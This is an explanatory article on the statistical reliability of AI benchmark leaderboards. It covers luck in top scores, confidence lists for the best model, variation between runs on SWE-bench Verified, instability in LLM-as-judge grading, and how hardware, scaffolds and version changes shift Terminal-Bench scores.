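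Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck inflates the top score. They draw random samples of a benchmark's items, rank all the models again on each sample, and measure how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeds its original score. (Each sample has fewer items than the benchmark because the ordinary version of this procedure fails when models tie.) On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, they estimate the inflation at 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so a new record may owe as much to luck as to progress.

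The team checked its method by choosing winners on one half of the items and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after.

### Multiple Comparisons with the Best

A corrected score for the winner doesn't show which other models might really be better. Multiple Comparisons with the Best (MCB), a method the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s, lists all the models that could plausibly be the best. Here is one way to apply it to item-level results.

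1. Take one model, say B. For each rival, divide the rival's lead over B by the paired standard error of that lead. Keep the largest of these ratios.
2. Draw 500 items at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model. This is called bootstrapping.
3. For each rival, take its lead over B in the new draw and subtract its original lead. The remainder is luck. Divide it by the standard error, and again keep the largest result.
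4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed. This is B's threshold.
5. Drop B if its ratio from step 1 is above the threshold. Otherwise keep it on the list.
6. Do the same for every other model.

No rival is better than the truly best model, so only luck could push that model's ratio over the threshold, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The finished list therefore contains the best model at least about 95% of the time. This holds even though the leader was identified only after the scores were in, because the threshold already allows for the luckiest of all the rivals.

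Suppose C and D join A and B on the leaderboard:

| Model | Score | Points behind A | Paired standard error | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | – | – | Below 0 | Stays |
| C | 79% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | Stays |
| B | 77% | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Stays |
| D | 70% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 | Dropped |

With four models, the threshold is around 2.1, so three of them could be the best. If A and B were the only models, the threshold would be about 1.64 and B would narrowly miss the list. This is a little stricter than the interval for the gap, because MCB tests only whether a model is worse. With a hundred models, the threshold could be as high as 3.3, and a model could trail A by 5 points and remain on the list. The list therefore tends to get longer as a leaderboard grows, even if the added models score poorly, which is a drawback for a leaderboard that accepts thousands of submissions.

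### How often the top model is the best

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies a bootstrap version of multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) to data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the researchers redrew the prompts, the model in first place was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time. The lists of models that could be the best, at 95% confidence, contained 8 to 35 models.

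"Calibrated" here presumably means that the researchers generated results resembling the leaderboard's. They needed to know the models' true abilities to check whether the winner was the best, and nobody knows those for real models. They also used fully synthetic data and a simulated version of Chatbot Arena, where first place was similarly unstable. The study is good evidence of how unreliable first place would be on a leaderboard with scores like these, but it does not show which real models Hugging Face ranked too high.

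The low success rates also make the problem look worse than it is, because they count every wrong winner equally, whether it is 10 points worse than the best model or 0.1. The Open LLM Leaderboard had many near copies. Hugging Face describes entries near the top that people had made by fine-tuning and merging other models, sometimes in more than 20 successive steps. On MMLU-Pro, the models in third and fourth place were 0.10 points apart, and their item scores had a correlation of 0.99 in Kotawala's data. Hardly any user would notice if a leaderboard put two models like these in the wrong order.

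In real results, too, many models could plausibly be first. Xu and colleagues used a related method that groups models whose plausible ranks overlap, and on SWE-bench Verified the leading group contained 13 of the 173 models. The two joint leaders each came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place model came first in 26%. The leading group had more than one model on 12 of their 14 benchmarks.

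First place is sometimes clear, though. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) reports a similar analysis of Chatbot Arena ratings that narrowed the possible winners to a single model.

### Nine models on MMLU

A reader who cares about the whole ranking of nine models has 36 pairs to compare. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Holm's correction, a common remedy, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Only the pairs before that point count as different.

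Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper about a free program for such tests, applied the correction to a published comparison of nine models on MMLU. Of the eight gaps between neighbours, three were not significant:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |

Three doubtful gaps out of eight is probably an overestimate. Chandrahas had only the average scores, so he or she invented results for individual questions that matched each model's number of correct answers, and treated the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test, which compares models on the same questions, could only lower the number of doubtful gaps, as Chandrahas acknowledges.

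Pairing could make a large difference. By the unpaired formula, each of the three gaps is 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors, so each would be significant without the correction. If the models' answers were as strongly correlated as those of A and B, the paired standard errors would be almost 40% smaller, and all three gaps would be significant even after multiplying every p-value by 36. Grouping the questions by subject might restore some of the uncertainty. Chandrahas also notes that the nine scores may come from different test setups.

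Checking a ranking repeatedly while results come in has much the same effect as comparing many pairs, because each check adds another chance of a false result. Khosravi and Huo (2026, *Rank Confidence Sequences*) simulated evaluations of six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times during each one. Standard methods meant to have a 5% error rate produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the evaluations.

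Khosravi and Huo's solution gives each pair of models an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that one model will beat the other on each new item. If that model isn't better, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the evaluation lasts. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the model is better, whenever someone checks, though the threshold must be higher when there are many pairs. When Kotawala applied a test of this kind to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, five of the nine gaps failed instead of four.

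### Picking a model anyway

Two models can both be on the list of possible winners without being equally good, because the benchmark may be too small to separate them, as Kotawala and Xu et al. both point out. An evaluator could show that two models are practically equal only if the whole interval for the gap between them fit inside a margin too small to matter, such as one point either way. For two models that disagree as often as A and B, that would take about 5,000 items, ten times as many as the benchmark has.

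A user still has to choose a model, and if A and B cost the same and are equally convenient, A is the sensible choice even though its lead is not significant. There is a 3% chance that B is really better, but probably not by much, so the expected loss is about 0.02 points from choosing A and about 3 points from choosing B. Significance tests are meant to prevent false claims, and a company can use A without claiming that it is the best.

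The interval becomes useful when the models differ in some other way, such as price. If B costs half as much, a buyer who sees only the ranks might pay double for first place without knowing that the gain could be anywhere from nothing to 6 points. With the interval, the buyer can decide whether that gain is worth the extra money.

A list of possible winners also suits how the Waterloo researchers described using rankings, as a rough guide to which models to try. Narrowing 173 models to 13 removes most of the testing, and a trial on the buyer's own tasks could distinguish those 13 better than another decimal place in their scores would. A list of 35 is too long for most people to test, so they would first have to shorten it by price, speed or licence.

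## SWE-bench Verified: how much a score changes between runs

A score depends partly on which items the benchmark happens to include. Scores for AI agents, which are models that work through a scaffold in many steps, also vary by chance between runs, because an agent can fix a bug in one run and fail on the same bug in the next. Researchers still usually run an agent once per item and publish the share it solved.

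In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs by testing three open models on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding; and Devstral-2, a much larger coding model from the French company Mistral. The researchers tested each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developer recommends. They ran each of these 12 setups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

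| Model | Scaffold | Average score (and standard deviation between runs), recommended temperature | The same at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
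| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Depending on the setup, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That range tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation, typically about 1.5 points, is a better measure of the variation. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. If a paper reports a 2-point improvement from one run of the old agent and one of the new, the difference may be due to chance.

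### Why temperature 0 does not help

A language model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). The model computes a probability for every possible token, and computers round when they add long decimals, so the results depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests the software processes together for speed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues took this explanation from earlier research and did not test it themselves.

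One different token then affects everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier text at every step. On one bug in Django, a tool for building websites, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. After that, the first run reasoned about searching for a particular piece of code, and the second about checking the source code in general. The first run looked in a single file at a location it had assumed, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The second searched a whole folder and fixed the bug.

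With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Nearly all pairs diverged within the first 1% of the text, but the standard deviations in the table imply that most pairs still ended the same way, with both runs solving the bug or both failing.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six comparisons, and in four it went up. A standard deviation from only ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases variation between runs, but fairly good evidence that it doesn't solve the problem. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have measured a worse agent without getting repeatable scores.

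Bjarnason and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents take on longer tasks. But on 500 independent items scored right or wrong, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed 2.2 points, which it would reach if the agent had a 50% chance of solving each item. On a 50-item benchmark, the limit is 7.1 points.

### One success in five, or five out of five

Repeated runs also make it possible to report more than an average. Suppose an evaluator makes m runs, and the agent solves a given item in c of them. Two measures describe what would happen if someone picked k of those runs at random:

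pass@k = average over items of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = average over items of C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal c/m, the ordinary success rate.

If an agent fixed a bug in 7 of 10 runs, any five of the ten runs must include a success because only three failed, so the bug counts as 100% towards pass@5. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, 21 contain only successes, so the bug counts as 8% towards pass^5.

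The three measures can be very far apart:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GLM-5.1 on AgentLens | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

The last row comes from *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), which used a different test. It ran the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on 16 programming scenarios, five times with a relaxed simulated user and five times with a rude one. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one never passed, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. GLM-5.1 has the highest pass@1 in the table but not the highest pass^5. The tests differ too much to compare the models directly, but a model with a good average can clearly still vary a lot between runs.

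Someone who wants to compare models, or who gives an agent one try at each bug and checks the result, needs pass@1. The 52.9% is relevant to someone who can pay for five attempts and recognise a good one, such as a company with thorough tests of its own. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to identify the attempts that work, so a user without equivalent tests will benefit less from the extra attempts.

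The 15.5% matters to someone who has an agent repeat the same job with nobody checking. Requiring success every time is a harsh standard. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Pass^5 is the chance that an agent fixes the same bug in all five runs, not the chance that it fixes five different bugs. DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 is 15.5%, but its chance of fixing five bugs picked at random is about 0.344 to the fifth power, or 0.5%. Pass^5 is much higher because the agent fixes the same easy bugs nearly every time.

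Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more consistent, citing Devstral-2's narrower gaps with the nano-agent scaffold. But consistency also depends on the scaffold. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the same model scored 24.9 points higher with five attempts than with one, the largest gain in the study.

### What repeat runs can and cannot fix

Luck with items and luck between runs combine in a simple way. Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of solving each item, high for easy items and low for hard ones, and an evaluator makes K runs over n items. The variance of the average score is then

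Var = (between-item variance + within-item variance/K)/n

The between-item variance measures how much p, the probability of solving an item in one attempt, differs across items. The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p), and it measures the variation due to chance in a single attempt. Averaging K runs divides the within-item variance by K but leaves the between-item variance unchanged.

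For example, if an agent solves each of 250 items with probability 0.9 and each of another 250 with probability 0.3, its expected score is 60%. Each probability is 0.3 away from that average, so the between-item variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The within-item variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. With one run, the variance of the score is (0.09 + 0.15)/500, and the standard error is 2.2 points. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 1.55 points, and averaging ten reduces it to 1.45. No number of runs can bring it below 1.34, because the 500 items are only a sample of the bugs the benchmark might have contained.

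The usual standard error for a single run, √(p(1 − p)/n) with p = 0.6, gives the same 2.2 points. It already includes random variation between runs, so a leaderboard that reports it doesn't need to add a separate term for that variation.

The variance in real agents' scores seems to divide in a similar way. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points on R2E-Gym implies that about half of its total variance was within items. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce its standard error only modestly, from 2.1 points to about 1.6.

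Repeated runs can help much more when comparing two similar agents. Suppose an update makes the agent in the example 2 points more likely to solve each bug. Both versions face the same bugs, so in a paired comparison the differences between bugs cancel out and only the random variation between runs remains. With one run per version, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points, which is too large to detect the improvement reliably. Ten runs per version reduce it to 0.8 points, which is small enough.

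Now suppose the rival is a different agent that solves every bug with probability 0.62. It also leads by 2 points on average, but it is much better on the hard half and much worse on the easy half. Its lead therefore depends heavily on the mix of bugs, and repeating the test can't bring the lead's standard error below 1.34 points. Repeats are more useful to a developer checking small changes to one agent than to a leaderboard comparing agents with different strengths.

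*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven leading models five times each on a small benchmark of 100 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but the gap was not statistically significant even after five runs.

### How many runs are enough

The calculation of how many items a benchmark needs, known as a power calculation, also works for runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gap, each agent needs about

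K = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

runs, for the same 5% and 80% chances as before. The 2 is there because both agents' scores vary. Bjarnason and colleagues worked this out for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had seen:

| True gap | Runs if σ is 0.7 points | Runs if σ is 1.5 points | Runs if σ is 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
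| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single run is enough to detect a 10-point gap, but only if the evaluator already knows σ, because one run doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

The calculation also holds the set of 500 bugs constant. Nine runs per agent can establish that one agent is 2 points better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it is better at fixing bugs in general, because the table of runs doesn't show how the scores would change with a different set of bugs.

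### Flawed items and the decline of SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks have flaws that affect every run. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had asked engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. One task's hidden tests require a function with a specific name that the bug description never mentions.

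An agent may fail an item like that every time, however good it is at programming. In the variance formula, the item is indistinguishable from a very hard one. Leaked answers cause the opposite problem. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of some bugs or their official fixes. A model that has memorised a fix may well succeed in every run. In both cases, more runs would make the average more precise but not a better measure of skill.

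OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on only the items that pass the audit.

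SWE-bench Verified has become less prominent since then. The results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a model launch from November, covers five coding tests and omits it, and the testing firm Vals AI labels its page on the benchmark as archived. But the official SWE-bench site still ranks models on it, by default with the same scaffold for every model, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484 of the 500 items. The Stockholm results remain useful because the randomness comes from the agents and the software that runs them, so it also affects newer benchmarks.

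### When the grader is a model

When a benchmark uses a language model as a judge, the judge can change its verdict on the same answer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a September study from Google, measured how often this happens. Four models judged answers from ten models, two of which were also judges, and each judge repeated its judgments ten times at temperature 0. The answers stayed the same, so any change in verdict came from the judge.

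On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 requests, two verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same answer disagreed 4.9% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in one item in eight, where the verdicts differed about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar rate, 5.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts. These rates could be too low, because Ayyagari did not stop the cloud service from returning stored copies of earlier verdicts. If that happened more with some judges than others, it could also explain part of the difference between them.

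Most of the noise averages out over hundreds of items. With Gemini as the judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten repeats. But with Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of repeats.

Ayyagari proposes re-running the judge at least five times for every published result. This is cheap, since two pilot studies with about 3,700 verdicts cost $33 in total, but it may not make the ranking much clearer. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to resolve. Six would still have been too small with a perfectly consistent judge, because 500 requests were too few. Across all the judges and both benchmarks in this analysis, the judge's randomness never made more than one additional gap too small to resolve.

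Re-runs are better for finding out whether a judge is unstable. They can't correct a consistent bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank its own answers above Qwen3-235B's, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B's answers higher. This could be favouritism, though some answers in the study were cut off early, and judges may have treated those differently. Ayyagari therefore also recommends using judges from at least two model families.

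### Paying for repeats

Repeating runs is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on one pass over nine models and nine benchmarks, according to a Hugging Face article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation standards. Eight passes would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Ten runs of GPT-6 Astra at one setting would cost more than $170,000 at the prices ARC Prize paid for single runs.

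Small models are much cheaper to test. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for the 40,000 attempts by Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face assumes for a newer chip, a run of all 500 bugs costs about $110. A university lab could afford ten of those runs, but probably not ten runs of a leading commercial model.

Evaluators on a tight budget should usually cover more bugs before they repeat any. SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 bugs, costs between $4 and $1,600 per run depending on the agent. For the agent in the worked example, ten runs of 50 bugs would give a standard error of 4.6 points, while one run of 500, which takes the same number of attempts, would give 2.2. Similarly, one run of 5,000 bugs would give 0.7 points, compared with 1.45 for ten runs of 500. But bugs suitable for a benchmark are scarce, and OpenAI had three experts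 review each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Once evaluators have used every available bug, they can reduce the noise further only by repeating runs.

The evaluator can then save repeat runs for agents with similar scores. If one agent leads by 10 points after a single run, nine more runs would add little, but two agents 2 points apart need about nine runs each. Rerunning just the bugs that an agent failed would save money, but it can only raise the score, and the result is pass@2 instead of pass@1.

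## Terminal-Bench: hardware, scaffolds and versions

Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck, but it can't reveal a problem that affects every run, such as a computer with too little memory. That kind of problem matters on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer. The benchmark's conference paper, *Terminal-Bench* (2026), describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks inspired by real work, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests.

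According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a task is a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. A container is a sealed-off environment inside a computer, with its own files, programs and share of the memory. The agent installs software there, runs programs, reads the errors and tries again, and the test script checks the result. In a multiple-choice test the computer only passes text back and forth, but on Terminal-Bench an agent can fail a task it knows how to do because its container ran out of memory.

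### Six memory settings and a 6-point gap

Anthropic ran into this problem while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a Google Cloud cluster. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Gian Segato traces the mismatch to how strictly each side enforced the limits.

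Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. The software that runs a container has separate settings for the amount it reserves in advance and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief overshoot could get a container killed. The official leaderboard used a provider that allows brief overshoots.

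Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Tasks lost to container errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources up to about 3x mostly prevent crashes. Container errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance. Most of the agents that crashed at 1x were not on track to solve the task anyway.

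Beyond 3x, the extra resources also let agents solve tasks in new ways. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while successes rose by almost 4. Prevented crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes during the installation, before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which model does better on this task, though Anthropic does not report it reversing the overall order of any two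 models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. On Terminal-Bench, other Anthropic models showed the same trend to varying degrees, but the company did not test other developers' models rigorously. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its model service slows down when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

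Anthropic recommends setting the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to prevent needless crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It suggests a limit of 3x for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The evidence that 3x leaves scores unchanged is fairly weak. If the p-value of 0.40 is for the rise of about 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is roughly −3 to 7 points.

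### How much of the ranking is noise

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups match. Even with identical setups, 3 points is probably too low a threshold for a benchmark this small. A 2026 reanalysis of the public results for version 2.0 compared 26 entries, each a model in a particular scaffold. Of the 25 gaps between adjacent entries, 24 were too small to distinguish from noise. The entries in 5th to 13th place all scored between 62% and 67%.

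Neighbours have similar scores because the leaderboard is sorted by score. Across all 325 pairs of entries, the reanalysis found no detectable difference in 23%, or about 75 pairs. Its label for these pairs, "statistically equivalent", is too strong, because 89 tasks are too few to rule out a gap of several points. The other 77% differed detectably, so the leaderboard separates strong entries from weak ones reasonably well.

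These results depend on treating repeated attempts at the same task as a group, much like several questions about one passage of text. Entries have at least five attempts per task, and an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Let ρ be the correlation between attempts at the same task. With K attempts per task, treating them all as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of

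sqrt(1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

The reanalysis found correlations between 0.5 and 0.8. For five attempts, these give a factor between 1.7 and 2.0, consistent with its finding that the naive intervals are only about half as wide as they should be.

A related problem is that the official leaderboards don't label their margins of error. For Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, the version 2.1 leaderboard on Terminal-Bench's own site lists 83.8% ± 1.2. The leaderboard on the site of Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, lists the same score with ± 2.3 (*Terminal-Bench 2.1*). The smaller figure is presumably a standard error and the larger a 95% interval.

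Both margins seem to cover only the variation between attempts. With 89 tasks and five attempts each, there are 445 attempts. Treating them all as independent would give a standard error of

sqrt(0.838 × 0.162/445) = 1.75 points

which is already larger than 1.2. The smaller number makes sense if the calculation holds the 89 tasks fixed. In that case, the formula from the SWE-bench example gives a within-task variance of 445 × 0.012², or 0.064, and a between-task variance of about 0.072. Including the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark raises the standard error to

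sqrt((0.072 + 0.064/5)/89) = 3.1 points

and the 95% interval to about 6 points either way. The published margin is fine for predicting what would happen if someone repeated the test on the same tasks. It is much too narrow as a guide to command-line work in general.

### One model in several scaffolds

GPT-5.5 has at least four scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI reported 88.0%, while Anthropic got about 81% using a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark, and the leaderboard in its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 83.2% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.0% with Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own scaffold.

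Whether GPT-5.5 beats Claude Mythos 5 also depends on the source. OpenAI's figures are 88.0% for GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Mythos 5, while Anthropic's are about 81% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. The scaffolds differed, but other settings may have too, so the scaffold might not account for the whole reversal.

The reanalysis of version 2.0 found large differences between scaffolds too:

| Model | Number of scaffolds | Gap between best and worst score |
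|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 points |

The reanalysis concluded that people should focus on choosing a scaffold rather than on deciding between the top two entries. This is sensible for the top two, whose scores are nearly the same, but it doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The reanalysis reported that it could not hold the scaffold constant and vary the model, because its data had only one model per scaffold.

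The results that Snorkel AI lists for seven other models help to fill this gap, because each model ran in two scaffolds. One was Terminus 2 and the other was made by the model's developer: Codex CLI for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google. These are the scores on version 2.1:

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 68.5% | 10.6 |
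| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 70.7% | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 51.5% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9% | 54.2% | 2.7 |

In this small group of models, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by an average of 11.7 points, about as much as changing the model did. Pairs of models differed by an average of 10.3 points in their developers' scaffolds and 13.8 points in Terminus 2. OpenAI's models lost 11 to 29 points in Terminus 2, while Google's scores hardly changed.

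The order changes as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro is fourth when each model uses its developer's scaffold and first when all of them use Terminus 2. But its first place is doubtful, because Snorkel AI's main ranking lists the same model, scaffold and version at 65.6% instead of 70.7%, which would put it second. The 5-point discrepancy is unexplained, and a reader who has only the model, scaffold and version number can't find the cause.

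### What a version number should mean

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 58.0% in Claude Code. On version 2.1, it scored higher in Claude Code, with 70.1% against 63.8% in Terminus 2. The benchmark's maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks between the two versions.

The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1 describe three kinds of fault. Nine tasks relied on online resources that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task required code in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests were written for the dialect of a different system. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable after the repairs.

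With Opus 4.6, Claude Code gained 12.1 points after the repairs and Terminus 2 gained only 0.9. The faulty tasks had therefore probably lowered Claude Code's score much more than Terminus 2's, although some of the difference could be luck. If all of Claude Code's gain came from the repaired tasks, its success rate on those tasks rose by about 38 points.

Two major versions have followed, and the score of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code has changed with each:

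| Version | Released | Tasks | Claude Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 44.5% |

The 50-point drop comes from the new, harder tasks in version 3.0, not from a change in the model. A Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without the version. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (2026), Alex Shaw, one of the maintainers, asks developers to cite the exact version when they publish a result.

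Version 4.0 kept most of these tasks but changed the conditions. Using Segato's method, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits generous enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. Leading models rarely reach it, though Sonnet 5, which used over three times as many tokens as Opus 5, sometimes did. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, writes that agents failed some tasks in version 3.0 because the budget was too small for the work.

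The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two had become too easy, which the team defines as every model in the latest generation solving the task five times out of five. Models refused to do another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved faults.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 switched places after these changes. In the Terminal-Bench team's launch results for version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, by 34.4% to 33.8%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that Fable 5 leads on version 4.0, by 44.5% to 37.3%. Removing the eight tasks can't explain all of Fable 5's gain, because even if it had failed every attempt at them, dropping them would have raised its score only to 37.9%. The rest must come from the longer time limits and extra memory, the repairs, a change in some other setting, or luck. The total scores don't show how much each contributed.

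The maintainers now number versions so that users know what to do with old results. Each version has three numbers, as in 4.0.0:

- A change in the first number means rerun. Something about the agent's environment has changed, such as the tasks, the instructions or the memory limits.
- A change in the second means regrade. Only the grading has changed, for instance because a test rejected correct answers, so evaluators can apply the new tests to saved work.
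- A change in the third means reuse. The changes are minor, such as better documentation, and old scores still stand.

Regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the software saves the files an agent produces and grades them in a separate container. Regrading can save a lot of money, since a full run may cost thousands of dollars. The numbering rule doesn't apply to older versions. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits, so it would have needed a new first number under the new system.

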